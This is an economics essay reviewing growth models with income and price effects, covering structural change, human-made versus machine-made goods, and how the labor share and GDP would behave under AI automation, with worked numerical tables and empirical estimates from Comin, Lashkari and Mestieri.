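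For the United States, they sort industries into two groups with roughly equal value added. Workers receive 72 percent of value added in the labor-intensive group, which includes education, health care and construction, and 52 percent in the other, which includes utilities, mining and information. An even split between the groups gives an overall labor share of 62 percent. As the labor-intensive group's share of value added grows, the overall labor share in the model rises toward 72 percent, even though the labor share within each group stays constant.

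Long-run growth per person equals the rate of technical progress divided by labor's exponent in the sector that comes to dominate the economy. Acemoglu and Guerrieri set technical progress at 1.08 percent a year in both sectors. Dividing by the labor-intensive sector's exponent of 0.72 gives growth of 1.5 percent a year, while an economy made up entirely of the capital-intensive sector would grow at 2.1 percent. When the elasticity of substitution between the sectors is below 1, the sector with the lower of these growth rates dominates, so the capital-intensive sector could dominate if its technology improved slowly enough.

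Their model also connects consumer demand to the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which growth economists usually attribute to technology. This elasticity is 1 within each sector, but for the whole economy it is below 1 whenever the elasticity of substitution between the two products is below 1.

Acemoglu and Guerrieri estimate the elasticity between the products at 0.76 by comparing the groups' relative values with their relative quantities. In their simulations, capital deepening explains between a sixth and a third of the postwar shift of employment toward labor-intensive industries. To estimate the elasticity, they assume that prices caused the entire change in relative demand. If labor-intensive products are luxuries, rising incomes explain part of the change, and the true elasticity is higher than 0.76.

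Acemoglu and Guerrieri make an assumption about investment that is less favorable to growth than Ngai and Pissarides's. They combine both sectors' products into a single final good, so the slower sector limits the accumulation of machines as well as consumption. In Ngai and Pissarides's model, only manufacturing supplies machines.

### Income effects that fade and income effects that last

None of these price-only models lets a household change its mix of purchases merely because it is richer. Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie (2001), in *Beyond Balanced Growth*, built a simple model in which labor moves from farming into manufacturing and services while the economy as a whole grows steadily. They used Stone-Geary preferences, in which a household first buys a minimum amount of certain goods and then divides whatever money is left in fixed proportions. Spending on good i is

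p_i × m_i + β_i × (E − Σ p_j × m_j)

where E is the total budget, m_i is the minimum amount of good i and β_i is the fraction of the remaining money that goes to it. For luxuries m_i can be negative, in which case a poor household may buy none at all.

The household from the opening example fits this formula. With a budget of 100, it spent 60 on goods and 40 on services, and with a budget of 200, it spent 100 on each. It behaves as if it needed goods worth 33 and then spent 40 cents of every further dollar on goods and 60 cents on services. As its budget grows, the fixed 33 becomes a trivial part of it, so the services share approaches 60 percent and the income effect fades.

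Ngai and Pissarides object that Kongsamut and colleagues get steady growth only by tying some parameters of their utility function to parameters of the production functions. Economists normally treat what people want and what firms can make as independent. The fading income effect is a bigger problem for long forecasts.

Timo Boppart avoided it in a 2014 model of goods and services by using preferences called PIGL, short for "price-independent generalized linear". The budget share of goods is proportional to

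(E/p_s)^(−η) × (p_g/p_s)^κ

where p_g and p_s are the prices of goods and services, and η and κ are positive constants. If prices do not change, a 1 percent rise in the budget lowers the goods share by η percent, for rich and poor households alike. Setting η to 0.26 reproduces the household's behavior at budgets of 100 and 200. The table shows the share of the budget that goes to services at constant prices.

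| Budget | Homothetic | Stone-Geary | PIGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 200 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 58% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 60% | 82% |

After a decade of 2 percent growth, when the budget is 122, the Stone-Geary household spends 43.6 percent on services and the PIGL household 43.1 percent, a difference a survey could easily miss. At a hundred times the original budget, the gap is 22 percentage points. If workers earn 40 cents of each dollar spent on goods and 80 cents of each dollar spent on services, as in the earlier example, the labor share would then be 64 percent with Stone-Geary and 73 percent with PIGL. A forecaster who fits both formulas to today's data has to choose between them on other grounds.

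In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) argue that income effects persist, because in their data these effects don't level off as countries and households get richer. In their sample of 39 countries, though, consumption per person at the 90th percentile in 2000 was only 18 times as high as at the 10th. Nobody has observed a population a hundred times richer than today's rich countries, so both a constant income effect and a fading one are assumptions at that level of income.

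PIGL preferences allow demand to respond differently to income for only two goods or bundles of goods. They also tie income responses to price responses in ways the data may not support. Comin and colleagues instead use nonhomothetic CES preferences, which have neither restriction.

### Nonhomothetic CES

This demand system defines utility U implicitly, as the number that solves

Σ b_i^(1/σ_C) × (C_i / U^(ε_i))^((σ_C−1)/σ_C) = 1

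where C_i is the quantity of good i, b_i is a fixed taste weight and ε_i is the good's income parameter. If every ε_i is 1, one can take U out of the sum, and the formula becomes ordinary CES. If the ε_i differ, a higher standard of living changes how much of each good the household needs, and by more for goods with a high ε_i. The formula requires σ_C to differ from 1.

The budget shares follow in a few steps. A household that wants to reach a given U as cheaply as possible adjusts its purchases until another dollar spent on any good adds the same amount to the sum. All the terms raise C_i to the same power, so at that point spending on each good is proportional to its term. The terms add up to 1, which means that each term equals the good's budget share s_i. Replacing C_i with s_i × E/p_i and solving for s_i gives

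s_i = b_i × (p_i × U^(ε_i) / E)^(1−σ_C)

Dividing the share of one good by that of another removes E, and taking logarithms leaves

log(s_i/s_j) = log(b_i/b_j) + (1−σ_C) × log(p_i/p_j) + (1−σ_C) × (ε_i−ε_j) × log U

The second term on the right is the price effect and the third is the income effect. Each has a constant coefficient, so neither weakens as people get richer. Fitted to the same household with σ_C at 0.5, this formula gives a services share of 69 percent after the budget grows tenfold and 85 percent after it grows a hundredfold, close to the PIGL figures.

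The two effects also change quantities differently. When σ_C is below 1, a service whose relative price rises takes a larger share of spending, even though people buy relatively less of it. An income effect raises spending and quantity together. Comin and colleagues report that relative spending and relative quantities have tended to move in the same direction across sectors, which price effects alone cannot produce if σ_C is below 1. Ngai and Pissarides cite older evidence that quantities changed much less than spending did, which they interpret as a sign of a low σ_C. Small changes in quantities could equally come from income and price effects that nearly cancel.

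To find how demand for a good responds to the total budget, start from the fact that the shares must add up to 1. At constant prices, this requires E to rise by ε̄ percent for each 1 percent rise in U, where ε̄ is the average of the ε_i weighted by spending. The income elasticity of good i is therefore

σ_C + (1−σ_C) × ε_i/ε̄

With σ_C below 1, a good is a luxury if its ε_i exceeds ε̄. An economy with three sectors illustrates the formula, again with σ_C at 0.5:

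| Sector | Initial budget share | ε_i | Initial income elasticity | Productivity growth, γ_i | γ_i/ε_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 30% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3% | 6% |
| Repairs | 50% | 1 | 0.9 | 1% | 1% |
| Entertainment | 20% | 3 | 1.7 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The average ε̄ starts at 1.25 and rises as entertainment takes a larger share of spending, which lowers entertainment's income elasticity. By the time entertainment accounts for 93 percent of the budget, its elasticity is only 1.02, because spending on a good that makes up nearly the whole budget cannot grow much faster than the budget. A researcher surveying rich households might then classify entertainment as an ordinary good, even though preferences, including its ε_i, never changed.

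### Which sector survives, and how fast the economy grows

Comin and colleagues put these preferences into a growth model with capital. Productivity grows at a constant rate γ_i in each consumer sector and γ_0 in a separate sector that makes investment goods. The exponents on capital are α_i and α_0. They measure real consumption with an index derived from U, scaled so that one good, the base good, has an ε of 1. If σ_C is below 1, the growth rate γ* of this index settles at

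1 + γ* = the smallest value, across consumer sectors, of [(1+γ_0)^(α_i/(1−α_0)) × (1+γ_i)]^(1/ε_i)

Only sectors with the smallest value keep a significant fraction of the workforce, and in general there is just one such sector. If σ_C is above 1, this holds for the largest value instead. The result also requires that the curvature of the utility function approach a constant as people get rich, and that households be neither too patient nor too impatient.

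Every sector in the model uses some capital. A labor-only economy is the limiting case in which all the exponents on capital are zero. The expression in square brackets then reduces to 1+γ_i, and when growth rates are small, the index grows at a rate equal to the smallest γ_i/ε_i.

One can also see this directly from the share equation. A worker who spent all their earnings on good i could buy as much of it as they could make, an amount A_i, so E/p_i equals A_i and

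s_i = b_i × (U^(ε_i) / A_i)^(1−σ_C)

If U^(ε_i) kept growing faster than A_i in any sector, that sector's share would eventually exceed 100 percent. If it grew more slowly than A_i in every sector, all the shares would shrink toward zero, so they could not add up to 100 percent. U must therefore grow at the fastest rate that keeps U^(ε_i) from outgrowing A_i in any sector.

In the three-sector example, if only price effects operated, repairs would come to dominate the economy because their productivity grows most slowly. With income effects included, entertainment has the smallest ratio. The next table compares results with every ε_i set to 1 and results with the values given above. GDP growth is chain-weighted.

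| Year | Repairs share, price effects only | Entertainment share, price effects only | GDP growth, price effects only | Repairs share, both effects | Entertainment share, both effects | GDP growth, both effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 1.7% | 50% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 65% | 20% | 1.4% | 50% | 42% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 76% | 18% | 1.2% | 43% | 55% | 1.3% |
| 500 | 89% | 10% | 1.1% | 22% | 77% | 1.4% |
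| 1,000 | 97% | 3% | 1.0% | 7% | 93% | 1.5% |

At these ordinary rates of progress, the shares take centuries to approach their long-run values. But they depend on how far productivity has risen rather than on how much time has passed. If explosive growth made productivity grow ten times as fast in every sector, the changes in the table would take a tenth of the time, and a thousand years of structural change would take a century.

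Repairs would instead be the sector that keeps a significant share of spending if entertainment's productivity grew faster than 3 percent a year. At exactly 3 percent, the two ratios are equal and both sectors keep a significant share, because the income effect shifts spending toward entertainment as fast as its falling relative price shifts spending away.

The growth rate of the consumption index depends on which good is chosen as the base, so it isn't a forecast of GDP growth. In this example, the index grows 0.5 percent a year in the long run if repairs are the base good, but 1.5 percent if entertainment is, because every ε_i is then a third as large. Consumer behavior is the same in both cases. Chain-weighted GDP growth doesn't depend on the base good. It approaches 1.5 percent, the rate of productivity growth in the sector that eventually takes almost all spending. Income effects raise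 long-run GDP growth here from 1 to 1.5 percent, because they move spending to a luxury whose productivity grows faster than that of repairs. When labor is the only input and σ_C is below 1, income effects can't lower long-run growth, because price effects alone already move spending to the sector with the slowest productivity growth. If the luxury is that sector, income effects only make the slowdown come sooner. If people also make the luxury without machines and without any productivity gains, growth eventually falls to zero with or without income effects.

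Capital changes the result, as it did for Ngai and Pissarides. In the full formula, progress in making investment goods raises the growth rate of every sector that uses them, and raises it more where α_i is higher. The capital stock eventually grows at a rate that depends only on γ_0 and α_0, not on σ_C or any ε_i, because households never have to give up entertainment to get the goods that go into a machine. Shifts in consumer demand can therefore slow consumption growth in this model without permanently slowing capital accumulation.

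Before the economy reaches its long-run path, income effects may even speed up saving. Spending on goods with a low income elasticity, such as food, is hard to postpone. As these goods take up a smaller share of the budget, households become more willing to wait for a higher return. If capital is scarce and interest rates are high, households respond more strongly to those rates as they get richer. Comin and colleagues find that, in that case, the capital stock approaches its long-run path faster over time.

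## Theory combined: one sector made by machines, one by people

Consumer demand limits growth most severely if people insist on buying some things from other people. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much output could still rise, assuming that a fraction f of the goods people consume have value only when a person provides them and that machines can make everything else in unlimited quantities. Economists sometimes call the first kind human-intrinsic goods. Chess tournaments are an example, since people still pay to watch human players who would lose to a computer.

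The household has homothetic CES preferences with ρ = (σ_C − 1)/σ_C, which is negative when goods are complements. It starts with equal amounts of every good. When the machine-made goods become unlimited, their terms in the utility formula shrink to zero and output rises by a factor of f^(1/ρ). The workers whom machines have replaced can then move to the human-only goods, each of which gets 1/f times as much labor as before. The total increase is therefore

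f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which is the same as (1/f)^(1/(1−σ_C))

If f is 10 percent and σ_C is 0.5, output rises tenfold when workers stay where they are and 100-fold when they can all move. Much of the gain therefore depends on former drivers and accountants becoming good enough at work that customers want a person to do.

The maximum increases in GDP that Erdil and Besiroglu report are:

| Human-only fraction, f | ρ = −0.2 (σ_C about 0.83) | ρ = −0.4 (σ_C about 0.71) | ρ = −2 (σ_C about 0.33) |
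|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million-fold | 36,000-fold | 89-fold |
| 10% | 1 million-fold | 3,200-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 4,100-fold | 128-fold | 8-fold |

They call the objection "rather weak" because even an eightfold increase would be explosive growth if it happened within a decade. They also consider that corner of the table pessimistic and think f is more likely to be 5 to 10 percent and σ_C about 0.7, which would let output rise by three to four orders of magnitude. World output has grown by about that much since the Industrial Revolution, so they argue that the same objection would have led to poor forecasts in the past. However, they cite no estimates for their preferred values of f and σ_C, and the ceiling is extremely sensitive to both.

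Two of their other replies do not depend on these numbers. The first is that AI systems might own property and buy things without any preference for human work. The second is that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not.

Homothetic demand simplifies the calculation because GDP grows at the same rate as the household's utility if prices are proportional to marginal utility. But homothetic demand leaves out the income effect.

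### Adding an income effect

The following example extends their calculation with round numbers for illustration and is not a published estimate. It uses the nonhomothetic CES preferences of Comin and colleagues. Labor is the only input to both goods. Productivity in the automated sector, a, starts at 1 and rises without limit, while a worker in the human sector always produces one unit. Human-made goods initially take 10 percent of spending (f = 0.1), and σ_C is 0.5.

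The strength of the income effect depends on the ratio r = ε_automated/ε_human. At r = 1, demand is homothetic. At r = 0.5, human-made goods are luxuries with an initial income elasticity of 1.4, and at r = 2, they are necessities with an initial elasticity of about 0.76.

To find the ceiling, set the wage and each worker's money income to 1 and scale the income parameters so that ε_human is also 1. The price of the human-made good then stays at 1, and its budget share is

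s = f × U^(1−σ_C)

A 1 percent rise in U therefore raises s by (1−σ_C) percent. At constant prices, that 1 percent rise in U would cost ε̄ percent more, where ε̄ is the spending-weighted average s + r(1−s). Money income hasn't changed, so prices must have fallen by ε̄ percent on average, and chain-weighted output Y must have risen by the same amount:

growth of Y = ε̄ × growth of U

Replacing the growth of U with the growth of s, divided by (1−σ_C), gives

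d ln Y = [s + r(1−s)]/(1−σ_C) × ds/s

Integrating from the initial share f up to s gives

ln Y = [r × ln(s/f) + (1−r) × (s−f)]/(1−σ_C)

As a rises without limit, the automated good becomes so cheap that s approaches 1. The ceiling is therefore

ln Y = [r × ln(1/f) + (1−r) × (1−f)]/(1−σ_C)

With r = 1, this is the earlier 100-fold increase. The table shows output relative to its starting level, with the human sector's share of spending in brackets.

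| Productivity in the automated sector, a | Homothetic (r = 1) | Human-made goods are luxuries (r = 0.5) | Human-made goods are necessities (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 (26%) | 5.7 (42%) | 7.4 (17%) |
| 100 | 27.7 (53%) | 14.5 (75%) | 44 (28%) |
| 10,000 | 84 (92%) | 23 (97%) | 560 (64%) |
| No limit | 100 (100%) | 25 (100%) | 1,650 (100%) |

When productivity has risen tenfold, the income effect has changed total output by less than a fifth. By the end, it has changed the ceiling on output by a factor of 4 in one direction and more than 16 in the other. A model that ignores income effects could therefore fit the early stages of automation well and still be badly wrong about where growth stops.

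Output growing 30 percent a year would take about 17.5 years to reach the ceiling with homothetic demand, and about 12 years if human-made goods are luxuries. These are upper limits on how long explosive growth could last, because sustaining 30 percent growth would require productivity, a, to rise faster and faster. Once the human sector takes 90 percent of spending, a would have to rise almost 14-fold in a year. If a instead grows at a steady 50 percent a year, output growth stays above 30 percent for about eight years with homothetic demand, and output rises about 12-fold in that time. If human-made goods are luxuries, growth stays above 30 percent for just under five years, and output rises about 4.5-fold.

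Even so, the income effect can't rule out an explosion here. As r falls toward zero, the ceiling falls only to about sixfold, enough for almost seven years of 30 percent growth. With the values that Erdil and Besiroglu prefer, the ceiling is between 2,200 and 22,000 times initial output under homothetic demand. Setting r to 0.5 lowers it to between 200 and 700 times, enough for 20 to 25 years of explosive growth. In their most pessimistic case, it falls from eightfold to fivefold, enough for about six years. Spending data suggest that labor-intensive goods are luxuries, so the lower ceilings are probably closer to the truth. But if σ_C is about 0.7, a preference for human work would shorten an explosion without preventing it.

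Living standards would rise by less than GDP in the luxury case. Baqaee and Burstein measure the welfare gain as the extra income people would need under the old conditions to be as well off as under the new ones. In this example, that is about 15 times their original income, although GDP rises 25-fold. Chain-weighting gives the early price cuts a large weight because automated goods then made up 90 percent of spending, but people care relatively less about those goods once they are rich. If human-made goods were necessities, GDP would understate the gain.

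### Where labor's share of income ends up

Labor earned all the income in that example because there was no capital. Suppose instead that machines alone make the automated good, that their output M grows without limit, and that the amount of human labor is fixed. Owners of machines receive whatever people spend on machine-made goods, and workers receive the rest. If we set investment aside for now, labor's share of income equals the share of spending that goes to human-made goods.

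In terms of quantities, the two budget shares are proportional to

- human-made goods: U^((1−σ_C)/σ_C)
- machine-made goods: (U^r / M)^((1−σ_C)/σ_C)

If σ_C is below 1, the human-made share rises with U. Since that share cannot exceed 100 percent, U has an upper limit. M can grow without limit, so the machine-made share falls to zero and labor's share approaches 100 percent. If σ_C is above 1, the exponents are negative, so U rises without limit as machine-made goods accumulate, and labor's share falls to zero. Neither conclusion depends on r, as long as both income parameters are positive.

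The income effect does change the speed. In the table, labor starts with 10 percent of income. Where human-made goods are luxuries, their initial income elasticity is 1.4 to 1.5. That elasticity requires r = 0.5 when σ_C is 0.5 but r = 2 when σ_C is 2, because a luxury has the lower ε when goods are substitutes, as Comin and colleagues point out.

| Machine output relative to start | σ_C = 0.5, homothetic | σ_C = 0.5, human-made luxury | σ_C = 2, homothetic | σ_C = 2, human-made luxury |
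|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 92% | 97% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99.7% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

When σ_C is 2, machine output has to grow about ten times further to push labor's share down to 3.3 percent if human-made goods are luxuries than if they are not. That could matter a great deal to people living through the transition, though it does not change the outcome.

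The result depends on output per worker in human services staying the same. If better instruments or larger audiences let a musician provide more each year, both sectors become more productive. The long-run outcome then depends on productivity growth and income parameters together, as in the structural-change models.

When people and machines compete in production, an elasticity of 1 is also the threshold for labor's share, but the threshold for wages is different. In a model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages as long as the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is below 1/α, where α is the exponent on ordinary physical capital. If α is one third, more AI raises workers' pay but lowers their share of income at any elasticity between 1 and 3. In the two-good economy above, real wages never fall, even when labor's share tends to zero, because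 a worker's pay always buys the same amount of human-made goods and an ever larger amount of machine-made goods.

### Trammell's example and the case for a vanishing labor share

The elasticity of substitution need not stay constant as people get richer. Trammell's Forethought essay uses the utility function

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human labor that a person consumes. This person does not seem especially fond of human labor. Machines can provide up to 10 units of utility, and people can add at most 1. Yet if L is fixed and K grows without limit, labor's share of spending approaches 100 percent.

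The reason is that prices are proportional to marginal utilities, so spending on machine-made goods is proportional to 10K × e^(−K), which eventually shrinks as K grows. With L fixed at 1, labor's share changes as follows:

| Machine-made goods per person, K | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Labor's share falls until K reaches 1 and then rises. Someone who saw it fall from 29 to 9 percent would have good reason to expect it to keep falling. A 1 percent increase in K lowers the relative price of machine-made goods by K percent, as it would under homothetic CES with an elasticity of 1/K. Machine-made goods therefore behave as substitutes for labor while they are scarce and as complements once they are plentiful. An accurate estimate of σ_C from today's economy could thus give the wrong answer for a much richer one.

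GDP growth is limited as well. From K = 1 onward, unlimited machine output raises chain-weighted GDP only about fourfold in this example.

Trammell's function also contains an income effect. If K is 5 and L is 1, labor gets 52 percent of spending. Doubling both raises labor's share to 98 percent, whereas with homothetic preferences the share would have stayed at 52 percent because the ratio of K to L is unchanged.

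Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, appear to prove the opposite. In their model, labor's share of income tends to zero under the following conditions:

- It is technically possible to automate every task, though not necessarily profitable yet.
- Machines and robots can produce more robots without human help, at a cost that stays bounded relative to the cost of capital.
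- Some households are patient enough to keep investing.
- Preferences are asymptotically homothetic, meaning that budget shares at given prices settle down as people become very rich.

The proof relies on the fact that an investor can buy any number of machines, while each person has only one body and limited time to acquire skills. As capital accumulates, wages rise relative to the price of robots, so every sector that keeps growing becomes increasingly automated. Workers can retrain and move into sectors that are not yet automated, but with asymptotically homothetic preferences, people do not shift enough of their spending to those sectors to preserve labor's share.

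The second condition can be a sharp threshold. In one of Ray and Mookherjee's examples, if a unit of robot services does at most half as much work as a unit of human labor, robots never replace anyone and labor keeps 50 percent of income forever. If it does more than half as much, labor's share tends to zero, provided the economy keeps growing.

Trammell's preferences are asymptotically homothetic too, which is why labor's share of a very rich person's budget settled near five sixths in the earlier example. The two results are compatible because machines by definition cannot provide Trammell's human good, which violates the first condition. Ray and Mookherjee analyze such goods separately and call their sectors "protected". With protected sectors, labor's share of income cannot end up higher than the share of spending on protected goods. Labor's share still falls to zero if demand is elastic,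 so that people gradually abandon goods whose prices rise without limit. Trammell's consumers do not abandon them, because at high incomes they want machine-made goods and human labor in nearly fixed proportions and so spend almost all of their money on whichever is scarce.

The disagreement is therefore about how people respond when human work becomes extremely expensive relative to everything else, and about how many goods are in fact protected. Ray and Mookherjee mention live music and handmade pottery as possible examples, but note that the human part of such goods could shrink. A concert can reach a larger audience, and sellers could redefine "handmade" to require very little handwork. Workers would then receive only a small share of spending on these goods.

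Labor can also keep a share of income without any permanently protected goods, if spending moves to new goods faster than machines learn to make them. Ray and Mookherjee describe an economy in which people spread their spending evenly over n goods, with n rising as they get richer, while machines take over only the first √n. Machines make 10 goods when people buy 100, and 100 goods when people buy 10,000. Every good eventually becomes fully automated, but the fraction of spending on goods that still need people rises from 90 to 99 percent. Demand stays nonhomothetic however rich people get. Ray and Mookherjee think these conditions would be hard to bring about, because the goods that still need people would generally become more and more expensive.

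Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, build a growth model around such a race. Goods form a ladder of rising quality. People make the newest and most sophisticated goods, machines later take over their production, and demand moves further up the ladder. Labor keeps a substantial share of income even though the goods are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. The rule that a σ_C above 1 drives labor's share to zero thus applies to a fixed list of goods. But the weights in their demand function move up the ladder by one step each period. Demand therefore climbs at a steady pace by assumption, and the model does not explain why it would keep up if automation became ten times faster.

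Trammell doubts that human-made goods will preserve labor's share in practice, partly because new machine-made products keep appearing. Another reason is time. The utility function above assumes that better machines never make a concert less attractive, but an evening at a concert is also an evening not spent on something else. The Forethought essay gives an alternative function:

u(K, L) = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

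L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human-made experiences, and N is the quality of the machine-made ones. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1, the person spends no time on human-made experiences, even if they are free. Labor's share then drops to zero instead of rising to 100 percent. Appetite and physical stamina impose similar limits, since each meal cooked by a person replaces a machine-made meal that might be better.

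Trammell also points out that many other things could stay scarce, including natural beaches and historical artifacts, and that competition can keep machine-made goods valuable however plentiful they become. If winning a lawsuit or a war depends on having more resources than the opponent, doubling everyone's resources may not reduce the value of an extra unit by more than half. Spending on such contests might then hold steady or grow as a share of income, leaving less for human-made goods.

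### When machines build machines

A household may want a human pianist, but hardly anyone cares whether a human assembled the robots in a warehouse. In the simplest Forethought model with separate production functions for capital and consumer goods, a fraction s of the machines build more machines and the rest help to produce consumer goods. If A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year and δ is the fraction that wear out, the stock of machines grows at

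sA − δ

Human labor does not appear in this formula, so a shortage of pianists cannot slow the growth of the machine stock. Suppose that 70 percent of machines build other machines, that each of these builds half a copy of itself a year, and that 5 percent of all machines wear out each year. The stock then grows 30 percent a year, and so does the number of new machines built annually.

Consumption behaves differently. Suppose people initially spend 10 percent of their consumption budget on human services, σ_C is 0.5, demand is homothetic, and the supply of human services is fixed. For simplicity, each machine in the consumer sector produces one unit of machine-made goods a year. A machine must earn the same whether it produces consumer goods or investment goods, so the value of investment is always 7/3 of spending on machine-made consumer goods. The growth rates in the table are annual rates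 at each date.

| Year | Number of machines relative to start | Human services' share of consumption | Investment's share of GDP | Labor's share of GDP | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| 10 | 14 | 61% | 48% | 31% | 20% |
| 20 | 190 | 95% | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 99.7% | 0.8% | 99% | 0.3% |

At the end of the 30 years, robot factories are still expanding by 30 percent a year, but a machine is worth so little relative to an hour of human work that this expansion hardly affects GDP. Over the whole period, chain-weighted GDP rises about 31-fold and consumption tenfold. Measured at year-0 prices, GDP would rise more than 2,500-fold. If human services were luxuries, the income effect would make growth slow down faster. If building machines required human labor, the stock of machines would grow more slowly, so the value of capital would take longer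 to collapse.

But owners might not keep investing on this scale. With σ_C at 0.5 and the stock of machines growing 30 percent a year, the price of machine-made goods falls about 41 percent a year relative to human services. An owner who devotes one machine to building others has 1.45 machines after a year, but these are worth 14 percent fewer hours of human services than the original machine was. People who invest only to consume later would therefore build fewer machines. If they discount the future by 2 percent a year, the stock would grow about 19 percent a year once human services dominate their budgets.

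Trammell's exponential utility function has a stronger effect. With the same machines and discount rate, consumption of machine-made goods would rise by a constant 0.35 units per person each year. That is 35 percent annual growth when people consume 1 unit, but only 3.5 percent when they consume 10. Trammell and Korinek conclude that saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent an explosion, but they identify this kind of case as an exception. Their result fails if people's willingness to give up consumption now for more later falls quickly enough as they get richer.

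Some owners may want machines for reasons other than future consumption. Trammell suggests that rich people could compete over who owns the most capital, and governments might want machines for military strength. If such owners used 99.9 percent of the machines to build more machines, the stock in this example would grow about 45 percent a year. When households spent 99 percent of their consumption budget on human services, labor would still receive only about 9 percent of GDP, because investment would be worth far more than consumption. GDP would then be growing about 40 percent a year and household consumption less than 1 percent.

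## Estimates of income and price effects from household and country data

In the two-good economy, the outcome depended on σ_C and on how strongly demand for human-made goods rises with income. Economists have estimated both effects, but for broad sectors such as agriculture, manufacturing and services. Standard spending surveys don't record whether a machine or a person made what a household bought.

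Prices and incomes usually change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. As a country gets richer, services often become more expensive relative to manufactures and take up a larger share of spending. Either higher incomes or the change in relative prices could explain the larger share. With a household survey, an economist can compare rich and poor families in the same region at the same time, who face similar prices. Any systematic difference in their budget shares then reflects income, or tastes that happen to differ between rich and poor. To estimate price effects, the economist needs prices that differ between regions or change over time.

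A country panel follows many countries for decades. If incomes grow equally fast in two countries but services become relatively more expensive in only one, the difference in how their service shares change measures the price effect. This works only if tastes aren't shifting at the same time for unrelated reasons.

### Estimates for three sectors

Nonhomothetic CES adds a complication, because the income effect works through utility, which nobody can observe. Comin and colleagues solve this by inferring utility from one sector's budget share. They use manufacturing as the base good, with an ε of 1, and rearrange its share equation to get an index of real consumption, C. Apart from a constant,

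log C = log(E/p_m) + log(s_m) / (1−σ_C)

where E is total spending, p_m is the price of manufactures and s_m is their budget share. The data contain everything on the right except σ_C, which they estimate together with the income parameters of the other two sectors.

Their American data come from the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews each household for up to four consecutive quarters. They use 60,925 observations of urban households from 1999 to 2010. "Agriculture" here means food eaten at home. Manufacturing includes vehicles and clothing, and services include housing, health care, restaurant meals and entertainment.

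When a family buys a car, its total spending and the share it spends on manufactures are both unusually high that quarter, which could make manufactures look like a luxury. Comin and colleagues therefore predict each household's spending from its annual after-tax income. They also predict local prices from prices in other regions, so that a purely local boom does not distort the estimates.

For the 39 countries, they use employment in each sector in place of spending, with an average of 42 years of data per country. In their growth model the two move in proportion. Using employment also keeps prices from appearing on both sides of the equation. Their main estimates are:

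| | US households | 39 countries |
|---|---|---|
| σ_C | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| ε, agriculture | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ε, manufacturing (fixed) | 1 | 1 |
| ε, services | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| Average income elasticity, agriculture | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Average income elasticity, manufacturing | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Average income elasticity, services | 1.20 | 1.14 |

Estimates of σ_C are below 1 in both datasets, and the sectors rank in the same order, but the size of the income effect differs considerably. The gap between services and manufacturing is 0.65 for US households but only 0.17 across countries, where the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.60. Estimates of σ_C from the country data also vary between 0.25 and 0.63, depending on which countries are in the sample and whether the equation controls for trade.

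Comin and colleagues then check whether income effects fade as people get richer. They estimate that ε for services is 1.75 among the poorer half of American households and 1.59 among the richer half. The standard errors are 0.19 and 0.16, so even a difference twice as large wouldn't be significant. These data can rule out a sudden end to the income effect at American incomes but not a gradual decline.

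India provides a better test because its households are much poorer. They spend an average of 52 percent of their budgets on food and agricultural products, compared with 12 percent in the American sample. The Indian survey lacks reliable prices, so Comin and colleagues compare households in the same district, month and income quintile, assuming these households face the same prices. This method can't recover σ_C, but it recovers the relative sizes of the gaps between the income parameters. In India, the gap between services and manufacturing is 0.78 times the gap between manufacturing and agriculture. The same method gives 0.80 for the United States.

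This similarity is good evidence that one set of income parameters can describe very different living standards. Income elasticities still change as spending shifts, as they did in the earlier three-sector example. In 2000, manufactures were a luxury at Tanzania's income level, with an elasticity of 1.15, and a necessity at the Dutch level, at 0.95. The elasticity of services was 1.29 in Tanzania and 1.04 in the Netherlands.

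### How much of past structural change came from income

To compare the two effects, Comin and colleagues calculate how much the employment ratios would have varied within each country if only relative prices or only real consumption had changed. They express each result as a percentage of the variation the full model predicts.

| Employment ratio | Prices alone | Income alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture to manufacturing | 2% | 98% |
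| Services to manufacturing | 27% | 84% |

The second row adds up to 111 percent because the two effects tended to partly offset each other. The claim that income effects explain "over 73 percent" of structural change comes from subtracting the 27 percent for prices from 100.

The best figure to cite is 73 percent, because the June 2020 draft shows how to calculate it, but other figures are in circulation. Comin and colleagues gave "over 75 percent" in a July 2019 draft, which is the number Imas cites, and had changed it to 73 by April 2020. Danial Lashkari, one of the three economists, gives "over 80 percent" on his web page. In Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy* (2021), Comin says "over 90 percent". The abstract published in *Econometrica* in January 2021 attributes "the bulk" of the change within countries to income, without giving a percentage.

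Some of the spread may come from estimation choices. The choice of which sector serves as the base good should not matter in theory, but using other bases lowers the price contribution to the services ratio from 27 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, which would leave 84 to 92 percent for income.

All these percentages refer to the variation the model predicts, which is much less than the actual variation. Nonhomothetic CES explains 29 percent of the variation in employment shares that remains after removing each country's average shares. Wars, trade, policy and changing technology presumably account for much of the rest. Comin's statement to Dartmouth that preferences explain over 90 percent of the "sectoral transformation" is therefore hard to reconcile with the model's fit.

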